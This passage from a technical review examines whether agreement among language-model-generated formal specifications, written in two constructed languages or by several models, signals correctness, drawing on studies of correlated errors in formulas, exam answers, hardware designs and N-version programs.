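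Some of the same researchers had already used this argument to choose among programs. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) change the task instead of the language. For example, they might ask for a second program that works backward from output to input, then check whether it is consistent with the first. They proved that a suitable change of task makes agreement stronger evidence than agreement between two solutions to the original task. The proof assumes that the model can't distinguish between some tasks, and that its chance of being right varies less between those tasks than its chances of making particular errors. It shows only that a suitable change exists, so a particular change may not help.

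They also give an example in which using a new form did not prevent the same error. The task was to select at least as many black balls as white ones. One program always selected equal numbers. The model had written a postcondition separately, but it repeated the faulty calculation, so the program passed.

### Random splitting of the seeds

A simpler way to get two languages is to split the seeds randomly into two halves and build one language from each. On task 135, none of the formulas written in the first language were right, so the seven right formulas in the second had no partners. The system instead accepted a wrong formula in the second language because it had seven partners. With contrapuntal languages, which both draw on all the seeds, the system accepted the right formula.

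Over the whole test, random splitting lowered the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 15% in relative terms, or by 34.5% if every task counts equally. This brought the method close to the plurality vote, so using two languages is apparently not enough by itself.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree shape, because random splitting drops the rule about shapes and also gives each language only half of the seeds. A language that lacks the fragments of a correct formula may be unable to express it, whatever shape its trees have. A better test would build both languages from all the seeds and drop only the rule about shapes.

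### Results on two sets of programming tasks

The test used 161 tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, and 175 harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with its reasoning mode on and off. Both are small, but larger models also have difficulty writing program specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave requirements together with faulty programs to GPT-5.5, and only about a third of its well-formed specifications were correct.

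There were no reference formalizations, so Dai and colleagues judged specifications by examples. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the right outputs in the tests and rejected at least one wrong output from every buggy program. GPT-5.5 wrote the 779 buggy programs for HumanEval+. LiveCodeBench had 2,587, including 1,618 wrong answers that people had submitted.

Each method could use 30 responses per task. The round trip is the check by Amrollahi and colleagues, which translates a formula into English and back. These are the shares of accepted specifications that were correct:

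| Tasks and model | No selection | Round trip | Plurality vote | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3% | 23.8% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen, reasoning off | 34.9% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen, reasoning on | 41.8% | 70.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen, reasoning off | 19.5% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
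| LiveCodeBench, Qwen, reasoning on | 28.1% | 41.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

Two languages did best in five of the six rows. Dai and colleagues report that, averaged over the three model settings, the relative gain over the strongest alternative was 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. The average share rose from 55.0% to 60.3% on HumanEval+ and from 42.7% to 56.6% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the LiveCodeBench gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, whose share nearly doubled. If each task counts equally, the overall advantage over the plurality vote is larger, about 22 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 7 to 37.

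The method also refuses far more often. It accepted a specification for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while the plurality vote did so for 73.3% and 48.8%. Multiplying these shares by the average accuracy per task gives a rough idea of what happens to 100 tasks:

| Of 100 tasks | HumanEval+: right | HumanEval+: wrong | LiveCodeBench: right | LiveCodeBench: wrong |
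|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 27 | 46 | 11 | 38 |
| Round trip | 27 | 38 | 10 | 42 |
| Two languages | 17 | 13 | 4 | 5 |

Using two languages avoids most of the wrong specifications, but it also misses more than a third of the right ones that the vote finds. This is still a better trade-off than AWS's unanimity rule, which hardly changed the share of approvals that were right.

Part of the advantage may come from refusing hard tasks, which a vote could also do. In this test, the plurality vote accepted the wrong formula for task 135 though only eight of 30 samples agreed on it. Requiring at least half of the samples to agree would have refused that task and probably many others on which the vote was wrong, but the comparison doesn't include such a rule. The earlier test on programs did include one, and Dai, Liang and colleagues found their method only 7% more reliable than that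 rule.

Dai and colleagues note that their method's coverage is closest to the share of tasks with a correct seed, which was 39.2% on HumanEval+ and 13.0% on LiveCodeBench. They treat this share as an upper limit on how many tasks any method can get right, but the limit isn't strict, because a method that recombines fragments should sometimes produce a correct formula from wrong seeds. Similar percentages also don't mean that the method accepted the tasks with correct seeds. In most cases where it accepted a wrong specification, no seed was correct.

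### The shared errors that remain

A wrong specification passes this check only if the model wrote an equivalent one in both languages. Every wrong acceptance therefore means the model made the same error in both, except for some cases that count as wrong because the solver ran out of time.

Across both sets of tasks and all three model settings, the method accepted a specification in about 190 of 1,008 cases. Dai and colleagues counted 216 failures, of which 84 (38.9%) were acceptances of a wrong specification. So about 44% of the accepted specifications were wrong.

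They also measured directly how often wrong specifications coincide. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, these shares were equivalent:

| | Both in ordinary logic | One in each new language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

This is the quantity C from the calculations on shared errors, measured for formulas instead of final answers. It is far below Althoubi's figures for multiple-choice questions. For the HumanEval+ tasks, 30 samples were on average as spread out as if they had been split equally among seven classes.

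The new languages nearly halved C on LiveCodeBench but reduced it by only about an eighth on HumanEval+. If all tasks were equally hard and samples were right as often as they were without selection (about 36% of the time on HumanEval+ and 21% on LiveCodeBench), the change in C would raise the share of agreeing pairs that are right from 56% to 59% on HumanEval+ and from 41% to 55% on LiveCodeBench. Less similar errors can therefore explain a good part of the improvement on the harder LiveCodeBench tasks but little of it on HumanEval+.

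The rule for accepting specifications also accepts shared errors. It requires only one match among the 100 possible pairs from ten formulas in each language. If the model writes a particular wrong formula 10% of the time in both languages, that formula will appear in both sets of ten with probability (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or 42%. The benefit of this lenient rule is that it can also accept a correct formula that the model rarely writes. Requiring several matches would probably remove shared errors, along with some of these correct formulas.

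Most of the remaining errors seem to be the less dangerous kind for someone checking code. Among accepted specifications that allowed all the right outputs, those from two languages rejected 98.6% of the buggy HumanEval+ programs, while those from the best alternative method rejected 92.8%. For LiveCodeBench, the two figures were 96.2% and 78.3%. With Qwen on LiveCodeBench, the specifications from two languages rejected every buggy program. The wrong specifications there must therefore have failed on the right outputs, either because they were too strong or because the solver couldn't decide in time. A specification that is only too strong causes false alarms but doesn't hide a bug.

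These figures probably overstate how well all the methods did, because a formula only had to reject one wrong output to catch a buggy program. The wrong formula for task 135 allows only one wrong answer, −1, so it would catch any program that returned a different wrong index even once. Only a program whose wrong answers were all −1 could reveal the formula's error, and the set of about five buggy programs per HumanEval+ task could easily lack one.

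### What the two languages have in common

Engineers tried writing one specification in several languages long before language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson described an experiment with specifications in three languages. They called the independence "syntactic only" because the same person had written all three. The criticism also applies to a single language model that writes a specification in two languages.

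Experience with programming languages suggests the same. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found that the choice of language had little effect on how often programs shared a fault. *Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (2024) was more optimistic about language models because the mix of error types differed between languages, but two programs can fail on the same problem with different types of error. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 81 of 146 comparable pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

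Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting among three programs as a share of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Mixing programming languages raised this share from 37% to 44%, and mixing models raised it from 27% to 44%. Contrapuntal languages may do better than ordinary programming languages, which are not built to force a different structure on each solution. But Dai and colleagues tested only one model at a time, so it is unclear how using two languages would compare with using two models.

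The two languages can also share errors that come from the seeds. Both are built from fragments of the same ten seed formulas, all written by the same model. If all ten omit a condition, both languages may lack a construct for it. When the method accepted a wrong specification, the seeds were more alike, with about 15% lower entropy than on other tasks without a correct seed. Like voting, the method is therefore weakest when the model repeats the same misreading.

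Changing the language also can't settle what an unclear description means, though it can reveal the ambiguity. In HumanEval's task 154, the program must check whether the second of two words, or any of its rotations, occurs in the first. The description doesn't mention empty words. Among 22 valid formalizations in ordinary logic, the largest class, with 13 members, required the answer "true" if the second word is empty, while a class of two required "false". When Qwen wrote in the two new languages, eight of ten formulas in one required "false" and all ten in the other required "true".

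A unanimity rule applied to the second language alone would have accepted "true". But given the same text and different constructs to write with, the same model more often gave the opposite answer. The level of agreement among samples can therefore depend on the language as well as the text. Dai and colleagues found this case by inspecting the results by hand, and they don't know how often such disagreements reveal a real ambiguity.

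Settling such cases takes either someone who knows the intended meaning or information from outside the text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses both for statements about Java code. Its system, Monty, runs the code on generated inputs to separate the candidates that the code satisfies from those it violates. It also translates each candidate back into natural language and scores it by comparing the result with the original sentence. If both groups contain a likely candidate, Monty shows the user a situation in which the two differ. For a sentence about adding an element to a list, that situation was an element with the value "null", which one of the candidates could not handle. On one dataset, Monty raised a small model's accuracy from 75% to 91.6%, although a program that knew the reference formalization stood in for the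 user.

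## Whether models share their mistakes: formal specifications, exam questions and programs

Using a second formal language changes how a model writes its formulas, but the same model still interprets the requirement. A second model might interpret it differently, but how much that helps depends on how often two models misinterpret a requirement in the same way. No published study appears to have measured this. The available evidence comes from repeated samples of one model, from hardware designs, and from tasks other than formalization.

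### Thirty specifications for each of 62 programs

Baldonado's 2024 University of Buenos Aires thesis, *Semantic performance-analysis of LLM-based autoformalization*, tested how far agreement among one model's outputs can be trusted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generated 30 Dafny specifications from the English description of each of 62 textbook programs. Dafny's prover grouped equivalent specifications and compared them with a reference.

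| Size of the largest class | Programs | Largest class right | Largest class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the samples | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| Smaller | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The specification from the largest class was right 87% of the time when that class held a majority of the samples, and 30% of the time when it did not. The plurality vote, which always gives an answer, was right for 48 of the 62 programs (77%), about the same as a single sample, which was right 78% of the time on average. Voting therefore helped only if programs without a majority could be left unanswered. For six programs, the right specification was among the samples but lost to a larger class.

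The most common fault among the seven wrong majorities was a postcondition that was too weak. One program had to return the position of the first occurrence of a value in a list, but more than 83% of the samples fell into a class that did not require the occurrence to be the first.

Baldonado then changed the prompt, asking the model to describe the variables, preconditions and postconditions in English before writing any Dafny. Accuracy per sample fell from 78% to 65%. Eight majorities were now wrong, and five of them had a precondition that was too strong, a fault that none of the seven wrong majorities under the original prompt had. For example, the model required a non-empty list when the description did not. Baldonado suspects that mentioning preconditions explicitly in the prompt led the model to invent some, which would mean that the new prompt introduced an error that many samples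 shared.

When Baldonado supplied a correct English breakdown instead, accuracy rose to 92%, and only three of 59 majorities were wrong. Most of the errors had therefore come from misreading the descriptions, not from writing Dafny. A second model would have helped with those errors only if it had read the descriptions differently.

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, compared agreement among samples with other signs that an answer may be wrong. Language models translated each reasoning question into SMT formulas five times, and a solver computed the answers. The table shows how often a wrong answer scored as more doubtful than a right one on each measure; guessing would give 50%. Grammar entropy measures how much the samples vary in their grammatical constructions, regardless of what the formulas mean.

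| Questions and model | Agreement among formulas | Grammar entropy | Trained combination of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, o3-mini | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 71% | 77% |
| Rule puzzles, o3-mini | 71% | 93% | 99% |
| Rule puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 74% | 54% | 76% |

The third row deserves little weight. Its published figures fit a sample of about a hundred questions with one wrong answer, so the 93% describes only how that one answer ranked. In the other rows, agreement is a useful but weak signal. The test scored the solver's answer rather than the formula, so a wrong formula that happened to give the right answer counted as a success.

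### Four model families and one hardware design

Newcomb and Ochoa came closest to measuring whether models share their mistakes when they gave the same 15 requirements to six models. The models' success rates suggest that different models tend to fail on the same requirements, but they don't show how often the wrong formulas had the same meaning. Amazon's ARc compares translations from several models, but An and colleagues did not publish each model's error rate.

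Hardware designs offer a closer parallel than exam questions do, because a program can prove that two designs always behave identically. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, took English descriptions of circuits and had four models from different developers write five designs for each. They sorted the designs by proved equivalence and counted how many of the four models had contributed to the largest class. The published totals for the 70 usable tasks break down like this:

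| Models in the largest class | Tasks | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 15 (42%) |
| Two | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Three | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Four | 19 | 18 (95%) |

When all four models produced the same design, it was nearly always right, but this happened on only 19 tasks (27%), so the true rate could be as low as 75%. Requiring at least two models to agree would accept a design for 49% of the tasks, and 85% of those designs were right.

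The table doesn't show that agreement between models is stronger evidence of correctness than agreement within one model. A class with formalizations from all four models has at least four members, while a class from one model may have only one or two. Also, when the largest class comes from a single model, none of the other models' formalizations match it, which suggests that the task is hard. A fair comparison would hold the number of votes constant. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) does this for exam-style answers by comparing several samples from one model with one answer from each of the same number of models.

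The experiment shows the value of an exact equivalence test. When Alvanaki and colleagues sorted the same designs by their behaviour on tests written by a language model, the accuracy of four-model agreement ranged from 43% to 84%, depending on which model wrote the tests. In one task, the tests missed a fault, so four faulty designs were put in the same class as 16 correct ones.

Models can also vote on whether a formalization is faithful instead of each writing one. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) accepts a theorem statement only if two models, both from Alibaba, approve it. On a benchmark that paired right statements with nearly identical wrong ones, both models approved 6% of the wrong statements and 60% of the right ones. About 16% of the statements they both approved were wrong. A judge from another developer might have caught some of these, though results from exam questions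 suggest that this isn't certain.

### The same wrong answer on exam questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models). For every pair of models, the paper measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

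Using models from different companies only slightly reduced how often they agreed on wrong answers. On HELM, two models from the same company did so only about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added about 8. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

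The link with accuracy is worrying because an engineer would naturally choose the two best models available. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked the corresponding question about single models. In a university course, 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, these were the error rates of the most common answer:

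| Model | All questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48–49% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 samples (80%) on 77% of the questions, a larger share than for either smaller model. This agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was correct, since the chance of error was 48% on those questions and 52% overall. These are older models, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller test of Claude models up to Opus 4.7. In that test, the two smaller Claude models also picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

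Even a real reduction in correlation may not prevent many shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models judging whether claims are true. They write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with the covariance written out, and it shows how accuracy and diversity trade off. Suppose both models are wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family. Both are then wrong on 4.2% of claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, where ρ averages 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. But if the replacement is wrong 15% of the time, both are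 wrong on 4.3% of claims, slightly more than with the original pair.

Their measurements gave similar results. With classifiers that infer a verdict from each model's internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, and two models from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With another type of classifier the order reversed, to 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

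### The Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. After an acceptance test with 200 cases, the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

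In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with language models that write and test code. Their 69 attempts covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test were then run on the million inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

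At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the problem, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Among the 13 Pascal programs, about three such inputs would be expected under independence, but there were 419.

Most of the faults involved two of the specification's 15 geometric conditions. Both require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The specification states this clearly, but many programs got the geometry wrong by calculating the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but they fit inside a circle of radius 1.

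Two other conditions, both involving angles, were ambiguous. The specification treats numbers as equal if they are close enough, but it doesn't settle whether to measure the angle itself or the rest of the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result when an angle is close to the limit.

Voting still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two members failed:

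| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Never failed | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

A common fault affecting 419 inputs explains most of what is left. The published counts fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs have this fault. A group of three then fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members come from these 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, or 31%. Voting therefore hardly reduced the chance of the fault, which is 37.5% (18/48) for a single program.

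Voting did remove the rarer faults of individual programs. The worst program accounted for more than half of all failures in the single-program column. Without that program, the average would have been 173 for a single program and about 123 for a group of three, a smaller improvement than the fall from 387 to 131 with it included.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The missile experiment used one specification, whereas Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages under three styles of prompt. The researchers first discarded programs that failed three basic tests, about 41% of the total. A randomly chosen program from the rest was fully correct 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%, less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

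Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Different failures often came from the same mistake. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most wrongly used a grid's overall dimensions instead of examining where the values lay.

The choice of models mattered most. The pair whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Stronger models generally had more distinctive failures. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A strong programming model avoids the simple faults that weaker models share, so its failures overlap less with theirs. When two strong models both get an exam question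 wrong, the question probably has an especially tempting wrong answer.

### Several samples or several models

These studies allow a rough comparison between staying with one source of answers and mixing several:

| Measurement | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors on true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both models accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Two faulty missile programs fail on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |
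| Share of the possible gain from voting among three programs | 27% | 44% |

Only the last row compares repeated samples from one model with samples from several models. In the first two rows, "same source" means different models from one family, and in the third it means programs from one agent system, often with different models. In every row, mixing sources helps, but the errors are still far from independent.

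Picking the best model may help more than mixing models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, and no combination did better. In the missile experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. But the researchers identified the best models by comparing their outputs with reference answers. An engineer without reference formalizations may not know which model is best, and mixing models at least limits the damage from a bad choice.

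### What carries over to formulas

The exam results probably overstate how often models would share a wrong formula, because they include agreement by chance. Suppose two models choose the same wrong option for a shared reason some of the time and otherwise choose at random. Kim and colleagues' figures then imply that the shared reason applies 40% of the time on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. Only this non-chance agreement could carry over to formulas, and even these rates may be too high, because Dai and colleagues measured 25% and 10% for wrong formulas from a single model.

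Ding found that a model's agreement with itself on multiple-choice exam questions came partly from the position of the options, which has no counterpart in a formula. For every model tested, agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on the four-option questions.

Both studies of programs counted coincident errors, in which two programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Only some of these would be shared errors in a vote on formulas.

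Programs, however, can vote separately on every input. Three programs with different faults can produce the right result every time by majority vote, as long as no two of them fail on the same input. A vote among whole formulas has to return one of the candidates, so if all three are wrong, the result is wrong too. The benefit of voting in the missile experiment could therefore be larger than a plurality vote on formulas can achieve.

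Another difference is that both programming studies used basic tests to remove obviously faulty programs before counting failures. Engineers can check a formula's syntax and types, but they often have no examples with known answers to test it against, so more careless errors will reach the vote. These errors tend to differ from sample to sample, so voting should be good at removing them, but misreadings that several models share would remain.

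Unclear wording probably makes shared mistakes more likely in formalization than in solving contest problems. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems for their precise statements and single correct behaviour, and they regard them as a best case for independence. Requirements are seldom that precise, and most of the errors in Baldonado's test came from reading the description. The missile programs show that clear text can also lead to shared errors if the models have the same wrong idea about the subject, such as what an alarm on a dialysis machine does.

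An engineer should therefore not multiply the error rates of two models, even if the models come from different companies. Asking a second model is still reasonable if it is about as accurate as the first, because it should catch some errors that more samples from the first would repeat.

With little new work, researchers could measure how many wrong formulas voting would catch. Newcomb and Ochoa have already judged by hand 450 formulas from six models. Researchers would have to match the propositions that each model introduced, then test the wrong formulas for equivalence, both within each model and between models. With only 15 requirements, the result would be imprecise, but it would be the first direct measurement of how often different models make the same mistake in a formula.
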